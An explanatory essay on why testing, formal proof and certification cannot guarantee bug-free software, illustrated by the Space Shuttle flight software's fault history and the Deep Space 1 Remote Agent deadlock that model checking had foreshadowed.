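# Why no certificate can guarantee software without bugs: the limits of testing, proof and audit for written and learned systems

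## What tests, proofs and certificates can each show

Software assurance is the branch of software engineering that provides evidence that a program will do what its users need. Engineers get this evidence mainly by running the program and checking the results, by reasoning mathematically about its code, and by having outsiders examine the program and how its makers built it. Systems that passed these checks have still failed in use, some after years without trouble, and people often conclude that nobody can guarantee bug-free software.

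The defensible conclusion is that no obtainable evidence excludes every fault in a real system in use. The stronger claim, that nobody can guarantee anything about a program, is false, because a half-page proof can settle how a small program behaves on infinitely many inputs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) come close to the defensible conclusion in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, where they argue that more evidence raises confidence in a claim about dependability but will rarely remove all doubt. The one exception they mention is exhaustive testing in a few specialised situations.

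### Faults, failures and specifications

Suppose a function is meant to sort a list of numbers into ascending order, but its loop stops one step early and never moves the last number. This is a *fault*, or bug, which is any defect in a system's requirements, design or code, or in the learned weights of a system trained on data, that can make the system behave wrongly. The function still returns the right answer for 1, 2, 3, but it returns 2, 3, 1 unchanged. Such wrong behaviour in operation is a *failure*. If the function ships before anyone tries a list whose last number is out of place, the fault is *latent*, meaning that it is present in software people are using but nobody knows about it.

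The list 2, 3, 1 will trigger the fault every time. Even so, it is now widely accepted that probability applies to software failures, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will cause one or when users will supply them. Bishop and colleagues recall that some software experts once thought probability had no place in the subject, since software fails systematically.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do. A specification for sorting must require that the output is in ascending order and that it contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as before. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns the empty list would satisfy the specification. *Verification* means checking a program against its specification, and the empty-list function could be mathematically proved to meet the shorter one. *Validation* means checking that the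 specification describes what people want. Even the longer specification could fail validation. A hospital that sorts its waiting patients by urgency probably wants equally urgent patients to stay in order of arrival, which the specification doesn't require. The US National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) reports that panellists agreed validation is harder than verification and that existing processes handle it less well. Several participants traced most problems in delivered systems to errors in the specification.

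*Certification* is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product or its development process meets a standard. An *audit* is an examination of a system, its records or its makers for faults or breaches. An auditor might read the sorting function line by line and spot the short loop, while a certifier might only confirm that the company reviewed and tested the function as the standard requires.

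### Testing

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) argued that program testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was the circuit that multiplied 27-bit integers in his university's computer. Testing every pair of factors would have required 2^54 multiplications, which would have taken more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these in its working life, but its users needed every possible result to be right because nobody could predict which multiplications would come up. A tester who treats the mechanism as a black box can only check a sample, which can miss whole classes of critical cases.

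Hardware is now fast enough to test every case in the example. At a billion tests a second, 2^54 cases take about seven months on one machine and an afternoon on a thousand. But word lengths have grown too. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion a second would take roughly 10^22 years. A million machines would still need 10^16 years, hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe. Testing the sorting function exhaustively would take even longer, since there are 2^640 different lists of just ten such numbers.

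Dijkstra's "never" has exceptions for functions with few possible inputs. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. A function of one 16-bit number has 65,536 inputs, and testing them all takes a fraction of a second. When there are too many inputs to test, a correct answer for one implies nothing about a similar one, because software is not continuous, as Jackson (2009) stresses in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*. A tester therefore can't reason from one case to its neighbours the way a structural engineer can infer that a beam that carries ten tonnes will carry nine.

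Testers who cannot try everything can still estimate how often a program fails. Suppose it fails on a randomly drawn input with unknown probability p. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. The value of p at which this chance drops to 5% satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so that n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If n trials produce no failures, they support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n. At any higher rate, n trials would all pass less than one time in twenty. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6.

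Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that put 100 low-risk patients in beds without heart monitors, and none of them came to harm. The risk of harm could still be as high as 3%, though the most likely value is well below that. A table in the international safety standard IEC 61508, reproduced in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, uses the same arithmetic for software. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, a system must handle 30,000 demands without failure for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99%.

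The rule applies only if the trials are independent and each starts from the same state, because a program that carries memory over from earlier runs may not have a constant failure probability. The tester must also draw inputs as often as they occur in real use, because a thousand short lists are poor evidence about a sorting function whose users will give it long ones. Someone must also notice every failure. Independence is often doubtful. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) lists reasons why failures cluster. A control system can drift into a region of its input space where failures are likely and stay there, or a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make further failures more likely. An assessor who assumes independence in such cases may claim too much, though Salako and Zhao also find circumstances in which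 the assumption does little harm.

Testing can support modest reliability targets. Bishop and colleagues recount that when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the plan required the main protection system's software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted this less strict target. Extensive testing under realistic conditions later supported it with high confidence. By the same rule, supporting the target for flight-critical aircraft systems, one failure in a billion hours, would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

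No finite number of failure-free tests brings the upper bound on the probability of failure to zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers an assessor who starts with some degree of belief that the software has no faults. The assessor's confidence that the next runs will all succeed approaches 1 only as failure-free operation continues indefinitely, and the tests would not be enough to bring it there without that initial belief.

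Testers of AI systems face a variant of the problem because they find and repair failures, then want to know what others remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets belongs to an unseen species. The procedure puts an upper limit on the probability that the next run reveals a new kind of failure, and the limit is valid no matter when the developer decides to stop testing. The developer still has to choose a tolerance above zero, and the tests must resemble real use or differ from it in a known way.

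### Proof

According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026), verification by proof checks whether the set of inputs on which a program fails is empty, while statistical reliability testing estimates how much of real use falls inside that set. The two methods can complement each other. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion runs by tests alone takes three billion runs without a failure. If a proof rules out failure on all inputs except those that make up a thousandth of real use, three million failure-free runs on the remaining inputs are enough.

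Dijkstra's solution to the multiplier problem was to reason from the internal structure. An insertion sort, for example, goes through a list from left to right and puts each number into its place among the numbers before it. To prove that it works, we show that after k steps the first k numbers are in order and the list still holds exactly the numbers it began with. This is trivially true after one step. If it is true after k steps, inserting the next number in its place makes it true after k + 1. The function stops when k reaches the length of the list, and by then the whole list is in order. This proof covers lists of every length, which no amount of testing could do.

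A *formal proof* is an argument of this kind in a form that a machine can check. It shows that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification for every input covered. Dijkstra had high hopes for such reasoning, and in his lecture *On the reliability of programs* he saw no reason why well-structured software should not eventually need zero test cases. Researchers have since completed formal proofs for entire compilers and operating-system kernels. The National Research Council summary says that modern programming languages and their analysis tools can exclude whole classes of defects. These results refute the strong claim that nobody can guarantee anything about a program.

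Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence is about what a sample of runs can establish about one program. Undecidability is a separate issue, which concerns whether a single procedure can give the right yes-or-no answer for every program. People sometimes confuse the two. TechWell's *Can We Ever Find All Bugs?* (2018), for instance, takes Dijkstra's remark as an axiom and concludes that finding all bugs is "undecidable, by definition".

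No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This basic result is called the undecidability of the *halting problem*. If such a procedure, H, existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when it runs on its own text. D then loops forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's output. This makes H wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

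In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Sorting correctly is one such property. Suppose a procedure C could determine, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. Given any program P and input x, we can build a program Q that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts its list by insertion. Q sorts correctly exactly when P stops on x, because otherwise Q never reaches the sorting step. Applying C to Q would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. With small adjustments, the same construction works for any other non-trivial property of behaviour.

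So Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, one that handles every program, always finishes and never errs. Practical tools may therefore raise false alarms, return "don't know", or accept only programs of a restricted form. It is still possible to prove a particular program correct, as the insertion argument did. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle work through them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, which is too many to check in practice, as was the case with the multiplier.

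### From intention to environment

A proof shows that a program meets a specification. The people who depend on a system rely on a longer chain: its users' intentions, the written specification, the code, the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions, the hardware that executes them, and the environment in which the system runs. A fault in one link can cause a failure even when all the others are sound.

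Dijkstra made clear that a proof about a program depends on assumptions about the machine that runs it. One of his examples, a short program that computes the remainder when a is divided by d, doubles a trial value until it exceeds a. His proof assumes exact arithmetic on integers from 0 to 2a. On a machine whose largest integer is smaller than 2a, the program can fail even though the proof is valid. Everything a proof assumes in this way, including the compiler, the hardware and the program that checks the proof, is its *trusted base*. In 1977, Donald Knuth sent out some code with a warning to beware of bugs: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in University of Washington lecture slides, 2014).

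A program can meet its specification exactly and still contribute to an accident. In Jackson's simplified account of the Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993, the designers wanted to keep pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so they required the software to disable it unless sensors reported that the wheels were turning. On the wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned and the wheels did not turn. The software disabled reverse thrust, as required, and the aircraft overran the runway. Tests or proofs against that requirement would have found nothing wrong, because the requirement itself mistakenly treated "on the ground" and "wheels turning" as the same thing.

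A certificate covers only some of these links, and often only indirectly. Many standards prescribe how developers should work, on the theory that good practice yields good software. Participants in the National Research Council workshop largely agreed that a mature process lowers the risk of a poor product, but noted that it does not guarantee a good one. Jackson cites a radiotherapy machine in Panama that gave patients fatal overdoses in 2001 because of poorly engineered software, even though the US Food and Drug Administration had certified it. He would rather have developers argue directly for the properties that matter, such as that no patient receives an excessive dose. They would also list what the argument assumes about the compiler, the operating system and the users, so that a certifier can see who is responsible for each assumption.

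Certification is a yes-or-no legal status for a particular system at a particular time, and the workshop's panellists thought that its value declines as the software and its uses change. Even a repair requires the whole system to be certified again unless the developers can show how far its effects reach.

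## The Space Shuttle's flight software: few bugs, but never none

From 1981 to 2011, NASA managers certified the Space Shuttle's flight software before every launch, because each mission needed new data and most years brought new code. The Shuttle could not fly without this software, because the vehicle was unstable during ascent and descent and most of its subsystems had no manual backup. The software became famous for having almost no bugs. Its makers kept full records of the faults they found, so we can see what got past an unusually careful verification effort.

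### Four identical computers and a backup

IBM's Federal Systems Division wrote the primary software, about 420,000 lines. During ascent and re-entry, four computers ran identical copies of it. Every three or four milliseconds they checked that they all had the same inputs and outputs, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), and the operating system dropped any computer that failed. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that there were four because NASA wanted the Shuttle to stay fully operational after one failure and return safely after a second. Voting takes three computers, and starting with four left three after the first failure.

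This arrangement protects against broken hardware but not against a fault in the program, because four computers running the same code on the same data will make the same mistake at the same moment, and the vote will not reveal it. In 1976 NASA therefore decided to load different software into a fifth computer. Rockwell International wrote this backup, about 90,000 lines that could fly the ascent and the re-entry. It read the sensor data that the primary computers requested and kept its own calculations up to date, but its commands had no effect until an astronaut pressed a switch. After that, the crew could not return control to the primary software.

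### How IBM and NASA looked for faults

IBM had almost as many testers as programmers. It put the testers under a different senior manager and told them to assume that nobody had tested the code. Spector and Gifford interviewed the IBM managers for their 1984 article, *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*. One of them, Jack Clemons, recalled that about 50 people had spent two years building some 1,000 test cases for guidance, navigation and control before the first flight. The testers in that area also read the code line by line, which produced more than half of their error reports and cost much less than running tests. IBM had not tried mathematical proof on the project. Clemons thought the program was too large and complex for it, and he found proofs useful only for small pieces of code with few real-time interruptions.

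NASA then had six to nine months between delivery and flight, in which it tested each new version with real flight hardware and used it to train crews. From 1988 another company, Intermetrics, also reviewed the software independently of IBM and Rockwell. Whenever anyone found a fault, the team followed four steps:

1. Remove the fault.
2. Identify its root cause.
3. Correct the weakness in the process that had let it escape earlier detection.
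4. Search the rest of the software for similar faults.

Before each flight, software managers signed a certificate of flight readiness, which they could do even if the software had known errors. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) records that NASA had 50 waivers in force against the primary software for one mission in 1992. A waiver is a decision to accept a condition, such as a known software error, as a tolerable risk. Three of the waivers covered errors that could in principle have killed the crew, but only in circumstances that established procedures ruled out or that NASA had not designed the Shuttle to survive.

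### The error counts

By the mid-1990s, the last eleven versions of the program had 17 errors in total, and the last three had one each. Commercial programs of similar complexity would have had about 5,000. By IBM's own measurements, its checks caught about 80% of errors before it built a new version and 98% before it released one.

Such counts can include only the errors that someone has found. Orr (2015), who had helped to verify the software since before the first flight, reviewed the whole programme in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* four years after the last flight. By then the team had confirmed 2,764 error reports, and Orr estimates from the proportion in later years that around 55 of these errors could have killed the crew. When the orbiter Challenger was lost in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the code still contained over 300 errors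 that people would find over the next 25 years.

That is less than one error per thousand lines, and very few of the 300 could have endangered a crew. But nobody could have given the figure in 1986, because it took another 25 years of testing, reading and flying to obtain. It still leaves out any errors that nobody found.

### The first launch attempt

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, the crew and technicians could not start the backup software. The cause was what Garman calls a "very small, very improbable, very intricate, and very old mistake" in the primary software, though everyone suspected the backup because the primary computers had been running perfectly for almost 30 hours.

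When technicians switched on the first primary computer, it calculated a start time slightly in the future for its repeating tasks, so that they would stay in step with the Shuttle's telemetry, the stream of data sent to the ground. If a start time had already passed, the operating system moved it forward to the next cycle.

The software therefore needed the current time, but four computers reading four clocks would get slightly different answers and might act in different cycles. The designers instead had the computers take the time from the first entry on a shared list of upcoming tasks, which was always a little in the future and identical in every computer. Only the first computer to start, whose list was supposed to be empty, could read its own clock.

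About two years before the launch, programmers had changed the start-up sequence to use a common subroutine to prepare the data connections. This subroutine contained a short delay, which put an entry on the list before the computer calculated its start time. Because the list was no longer empty, the computer took that entry as the current time. At first this did no harm because the entry was close enough to the true time. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to fix an unrelated problem, a possible overload during flight control. From then on, each time the first computer started, there was a 1 in 67 chance that its start time would appear to have passed already.

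Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the true time is 100 milliseconds, the calculated start time is 110, and the entry on the list is 115. The computer treats 115 as the present, so it concludes that 110 has already passed. If a cycle lasts 40 milliseconds, the operating system moves the start to 150, and everything that depends on it runs one cycle late.

Almost everything in the primary software did depend on it. One exception was the task that collected commands sent up by Mission Control, which still ran on time and so was one cycle ahead of the rest. The backup's designers had designed it to ignore any data connection on which the primary software made an unexpected request, so that a failing primary could not corrupt it. The early requests were made on two of the four groups of critical connections, so the backup ignored both groups and could never synchronize with the primary.

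Engineers restarted the primary computers that night and the problem disappeared. They knew it could not arise in flight once the computers had started correctly, and that they could test for it by switching on the backup. NASA launched the Shuttle on Sunday 12 April, and an IBM analyst worked out the cause about eight hours after lift-off.

The tests had little chance of exposing this fault. It took its harmful form only late in the test programme, and most simulations began from a saved state because a fresh start took more resources. Even a laboratory that always started afresh would have needed about 200 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. To notice anything wrong, it would also have needed either the backup or an accurate model of the telemetry. Garman reports that the problem apparently did occur in one laboratory about four months before the flight. A tester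 who saw it would have been tempted to try again, and the second attempt would almost certainly have worked.

### The lock-up of all four computers

On 30 September 1981, the crew of the second flight were practising an emergency landing at Rota in Spain when all four simulated primary computers stopped responding and large crosses covered the displays. After ten seconds the crew switched to the backup, which took over. The software on the first flight had contained the same fault.

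The cause was in the software that controlled the propellant valves. The Shuttle had large engines for manoeuvring in orbit and small jets for steering, and the two systems had separate tanks. In some emergencies the software connected them so that the small jets could burn propellant from the large engines' tanks. It did this in several passes, using a stored number to track which section of code to run next.

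In the exercise, all three main engines failed. The third failure came so soon after the second that the valve software restarted before its first run had finished setting up. Orr puts the dangerous interval at between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds. Nothing reset the stored number, which no longer matched any section of the code. The programmers had included no check for this, so the computers jumped to unrelated instructions.

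Those instructions happened to alter the word that records the processor's status. The altered word indicated an arithmetic overflow and turned on an interrupt that was normally off. The operating system recorded the overflow and restored the status word with the overflow still marked, so it detected the same overflow again. It repeated this every 345 microseconds and never ran anything else. Clemons told Spector and Gifford about a different trigger, in which the crew stopped a fuel dump and the software later restarted it, but he gave the same underlying cause, a counter that the software had failed to reset.

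IBM noticed that the fault resembled several milder ones in code that needed more than one pass to finish. Managers gave the reports to three recent graduates, who spent a week and a half devising seven questions to expose such faults. Orr lists questions of this kind, such as what the code does if it restarts before finishing, or if a value that should stay constant changes halfway through. In a trial on a few modules, analysts using the seven questions found every known fault and raised a few false alarms. IBM then had its whole staff apply the questions to all the code, and they found about 35 suspected faults, 17 of them real. The one serious fault could have switched off safety checks on the solid rocket boosters during ascent if the countdown had been interrupted. IBM corrected it before the second flight.

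### The fault that the audit missed

The audit should also have found another fault in the valve software, in the order in which valves opened and closed. The fault was aboard from the first flight until Challenger's last. The requirements gave one order for an *intact abort*, in which the Shuttle can still reach a runway or orbit, and another for a *contingency abort*, in which more than one main engine has failed and the crew will probably have to bail out. Both orders left the valves in the same positions, but the second was meant to keep propellant flowing to the small jets throughout.

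Suppose one main engine failed and the software began to connect the tanks for an intact abort. If a second engine failed within the next 1.5 seconds, the emergency became a contingency abort and a key value changed while the valve sequence was still running. The jets could then receive commands to fire with no propellant available. The software that monitored them would mark them as failed and stop using them. With only one main engine still running, the Shuttle needed those jets to control its roll.

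The audit questions specifically asked about values that change partway through a sequence of several passes. The team's later analysis concluded that the method was adequate and that someone had probably examined this one and explained it away. The questions could identify a suspicious value, but an analyst then had to decide whether the dangerous sequence of events could happen. The requirements for moving from one kind of abort to the other were unclear, so an analyst could have wrongly dismissed the sequence as impossible.

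IBM staff found the fault in March 1986, six weeks after the loss of Challenger, while reviewing the code for a change connected with new flight computers. No test had used the timing needed to trigger it. Simulator crews rarely practised contingency aborts, and the fault could appear only during one 1.5-second period in each ascent.

### Why more tests would not have been enough

Orr's other examples involve similarly narrow circumstances. One bug would have mattered only if a main engine failed within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition. During that time, the software recorded the number of engines previously running as zero instead of three. A contractor found the bug in 1988 by reading the code. The team acknowledged that the possible combinations of failures and timings were unlimited, and it could simulate only a few. Before the first flight, the team could run only three single-computer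 tests at a time. Orr had three hours each weekend for a calibration test that needed 18 hours, so one run took six or seven weeks.

Some tests reached the faulty code and still missed the fault. From 1983, an astronaut who typed an invalid number for one of the flight-control actuators would correctly see an error message, but the software would also overwrite tables that other parts of the system needed. A programmer had left out a pair of statements marking where a block of code began and ended. Testers had tried both valid and invalid numbers. They confirmed that the message and the actuators were correct, but they had not recorded the part of memory where the damage occurred. Developers found the omission in April 1986.

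Another fault involved a mistaken belief about hardware. The software sent one command to arm the device that released the boosters and the external fuel tank, and a second to fire it. The interval between the two commands changed if two pieces of code ran in the same cycle, and Orr puts the chance of that at 1 in 6. Engineers who noticed this in July 1984 expected the device to work anyway. A hardware test in late August, just before a planned launch, showed that it would not, and NASA delayed the flight for two days to correct the software. The faulty version had been aboard in June, when a launch attempt ended on the pad after the main engines had started but before the boosters were lit.

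### What the backup could and could not do

The backup rescued the crew in the Rota simulation because the computers had stopped but the Shuttle was still controllable. It would not have helped with the valve fault. By the time a crew switched over, the valves would already have cut off propellant to the jets, so the backup could not have used them to steer.

Rockwell had also written the backup from the same requirements and algorithms that IBM used, so an error in a requirement would have affected all five computers. The National Research Council pointed out in 1993 that the backup could therefore protect only against coding errors, and only partly against those, because separate programmers often make the same mistakes.

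Connecting the two systems made further errors possible. The start-up fault of 1981 would have been harmless without the backup, and Garman recorded that people on the project still argued over whether the backup had made the whole system more reliable. Intermetrics later reported four crew-threatening problems between the primary and the backup. One could have shut down all the main engines, and the other three could have destroyed the orbiter if the crew had needed the backup during an aborted ascent. The National Research Council says that another such fault, which involved passing guidance values to the backup in the wrong order, was present on a flight, but Orr says that a simulator team caught it first.

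### The 1993 review

NASA commissioned the National Research Council's review in 1991, when managers wanted to end Intermetrics's independent checking. They thought the process was mature enough to do without the checks, which cost $3.2 million a year out of roughly $100 million for the flight software. The review committee disagreed, and NASA kept the checks. The committee judged both the software and the process to be of high quality, but it had several criticisms.

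Inspectors at IBM and Rockwell paid little attention to rare conditions such as crew mistakes and multiple hardware failures. The committee cited an earlier analysis by Herbert Hecht, who found that handling rare conditions better could have prevented over half of the failures in his sample of late-stage tests and over two-thirds of the most severe ones. The inspectors also concentrated on whether the code matched the requirements, and nobody was clearly responsible for checking that the requirements suited the whole vehicle.

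In May 1992 the crew of the orbiter Endeavour were trying to rescue an Intelsat communications satellite when the Shuttle's software could not calculate the engine firings for the rendezvous. The software repeated a calculation that should have settled on an answer but never did, because it held the Shuttle's position and velocity to a higher precision than the limits on the calculation. The crew nearly had to abandon the rescue before controllers got round the problem by sending up a suitable value from the ground. The requirements had specified these precisions, so IBM's code met its specification, and it had passed every preflight test.

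Intermetrics had earlier built a tool to look for such mismatches and found more than 3,400 in the primary software. To save money, the programme's managers had limited the detailed investigation to safety-critical functions, which did not include the rendezvous calculation. The committee thought Intermetrics might well have found the fault if it had been free to continue. It recommended that the independent checkers answer to someone outside the Shuttle programme.

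The committee also found gaps in how NASA handled dangers it already knew about. In 1979 the company TRW had identified 38 ways the software might behave hazardously, but by 1992 the developers seemed unaware of this analysis. While looking into something else, committee members found three error reports that had originally carried one of the two most serious ratings. A single manager had signed them off at the lowest rating, without a decision by the board that was supposed to review all detected errors. The committee could not tell how many more such reports there were.

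### The record after Challenger

The Shuttle did not fly for more than two and a half years after the loss of Challenger, and in that time NASA and its contractors used what they knew about past faults to search for similar ones. They found five crew-threatening faults in code that had already flown. Orr lists none discovered after flights resumed in September 1988, although the Shuttle flew until July 2011. This is strong evidence that the process worked, but it does not rule out faults that would appear only in circumstances that never arose.

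None of the crew-threatening faults ever caused a failure in flight. The National Research Council counted twelve lesser errors that had appeared in flight by 1993. Three threatened the mission, and crews or controllers worked around the other nine. According to the council's 1996 case study, no crew had yet needed to switch to the backup.

Orr also quotes estimates from *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a 2011 NASA study by Teri Hamlin. It puts the chance of a fatal software failure during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 for one of the last flights, in 2011. The improvement was probably more than sevenfold, because the first estimate excludes failures the crew would have survived by ejecting, and later crews had no ejection seats.

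These figures come from a risk model. By themselves, the Shuttle's 135 flights without a software disaster could only support an upper limit of about 1 in 45 on the risk per flight. Other dangers also declined, and the estimated chance of losing the crew and vehicle from any cause fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90. Software errors during ascent therefore made up about 2% of the total risk at both dates, and rose from seventh to sixth place on NASA's list of the greatest dangers.

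## Deep Space 1: a bug found by formal analysis that recurred in unchecked code

IBM had judged the Shuttle's software too complex for mathematical proof. In 1997 researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tried a more automatic kind of formal analysis on part of another complex program, the Remote Agent. They found a fault that testing would probably have missed. Two years later a fault of the same kind, in code they had not analysed, stopped the Remote Agent while it was controlling the Deep Space 1 spacecraft.

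NASA launched the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. NASA's Ames Research Center had developed the Remote Agent software with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission. Controllers usually send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. They could instead give the Remote Agent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and it would work out the commands on board. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an *executive* carried out the schedule, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone detected breakdowns and suggested repairs. All three were an older kind of artificial intelligence, which reasons from descriptions that engineers write by hand.

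The executive ran many tasks concurrently, switching the processor from one to another. A program has a *race condition* if its result depends on the order in which the tasks' steps happen to run, and some orders give a wrong result. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such tasks in about 5.5 trillion. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues point out in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the order is uncontrolled during tests and varies with the operating system and whatever else is running.

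### Searching every state of a model

*Model checking* automatically searches all the reachable states of a finite model for one that breaks a stated property. A state specifies how far each task has got and the value of every variable. The search starts from the initial state, follows every possible next step, and records the states it has visited to avoid exploring them again.

This takes far less work than trying every order, because many orders pass through the same states. Two ten-step tasks have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, and three have 1,331. But adding one variable with 1,000 possible values could turn those 1,331 states into more than a million, so a model has to leave out most of what a real program stores.

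The Ames group used SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. When SPIN finds a violation, it prints the steps that lead to it. It also reports any *deadlock*, a state in which tasks are waiting for one another and none can continue. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) explains that a search that finds no violations certifies the property for all executions of the model. The search does not establish that the program behaves like the model.

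### The 1997 study

The study covered the part of the executive that kept tasks from interfering with one another. For example, one task might need the camera on while another tried to turn it off. Each task therefore had to use a shared table to lock any condition it depended on. A database recorded which conditions held on the spacecraft. A monitoring task, called the daemon, compared the table with the database whenever either changed and dealt with any locked condition that had failed.

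Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP, the executive's programming language, to a 500-line model in SPIN's own language. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and included only a few tasks and conditions. They then stated two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it.

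In the logical notation that SPIN uses, the second property has the form

□ (broken → ◇ informed),

where □ means "at every point in the run" and ◇ means "then or at some later point". A run violates it if a condition breaks and the tasks that rely on it never find out.

The models had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN searched each in 20 seconds or less. Building the models took about 12 person-weeks. The searches exposed five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth merely made some code run twice. The Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors any other way.

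The violation of the first property shows that such faults can depend on precise timing. The programmers had made sure that a task would release its locks if the daemon interrupted it, but they had not protected the release itself. If the interruption came just as the task was releasing a lock, the task ended with the lock still in place.

### How the daemon missed an event

One of the other errors matters most here. When the daemon had nothing to do, it went to sleep, which means that it stopped running until the system signalled a change in the table or the database. A change might also occur while the daemon was busy, so the programmers had the system count the changes. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the current count with the count it had stored earlier. SPIN found the following sequence, to which I have added made-up counts:

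1. The daemon checks the lock table against the database, and they agree.
2. It compares the counts. Both are 7, so there is no new change to deal with, and the daemon's next instruction will put it to sleep.
3. Before that instruction runs, a condition fails on the spacecraft. The count rises to 8 and the system sends its signal. The signal wakes only tasks that are already asleep, so it has no effect on the daemon.
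4. The daemon goes to sleep. It will not deal with the failed condition unless some later change wakes it.

The counter works if the event arrives before the comparison. The fault occurs when the event arrives in the brief gap between the comparison and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting both steps inside a *critical section*, a stretch of code during which the system cannot switch to another task. The event must then arrive either before the comparison, so the counts differ and the daemon checks again, or after the daemon has gone to sleep, so the signal wakes it.

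### Testing on the ground

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes the Remote Agent team's pre-flight tests. The most realistic ground computers were in heavy demand and could not run faster than real time, so the team completed only 10 tests in four weeks on one of them. The cheapest could run seven times faster than real time with a simulated spacecraft. The team tried hundreds of combinations of goals, starting conditions and breakdowns on the cheaper machines, and used the realistic ones mainly for the expected scenario.

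Testers and developers filed 580 problem reports in two years, according to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000). The team had designed its formal tests to check the hand-written descriptions of the spacecraft, and only incidentally tested the general-purpose code that used them. The fault that stopped the Remote Agent was in that code. Bernard and colleagues concluded that the team should have formally verified it, and argued that doing so would have been worthwhile because later missions could reuse the code unchanged.

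The Remote Agent was a flight experiment, so it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. To protect the mission, its designers let either ground controllers or the spacecraft's fault-protection software disable it completely with a single command.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control at about 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999, when the spacecraft was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. At around 7 a.m. the next day, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Its executive was stuck, but the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. Engineers gathered information using the executive's low-level commands, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met. By late afternoon they had traced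 the problem to a missing critical section.

The faulty code followed the same pattern as the daemon's. A task compared two counts to check whether an event had occurred, and went to sleep if it had not. In flight, the event arrived between the comparison and the sleep. The daemon might have woken at the next change, but this task was exchanging signals with a second one. The second task had sent its signal and was waiting for a reply, which the first would send only after waking, so neither could continue.

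The deadlock had not occurred in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure imply a failure rate below one per 100 hours, at 95% confidence. At one failure per 100 hours, the chance of a failure within the first 20 hours is 18%, so a deadlock on the first day did not strongly contradict the test results.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes Nicola Muscettola of Ames as saying that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. The bug depended on small timing differences that a ground computer might never reproduce, so although 3,000 clean runs would normally support a failure rate below one in 1,000, that limit may not have applied in flight.

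### The patch that stayed on the ground

The team quickly wrote a patch and designed a six-hour scenario to meet the remaining objectives, then tested the two together overnight. On Wednesday the Deep Space 1 project agreed to run the scenario but decided not to send the patch to the spacecraft, because the patch had been tested too little and the project thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours.

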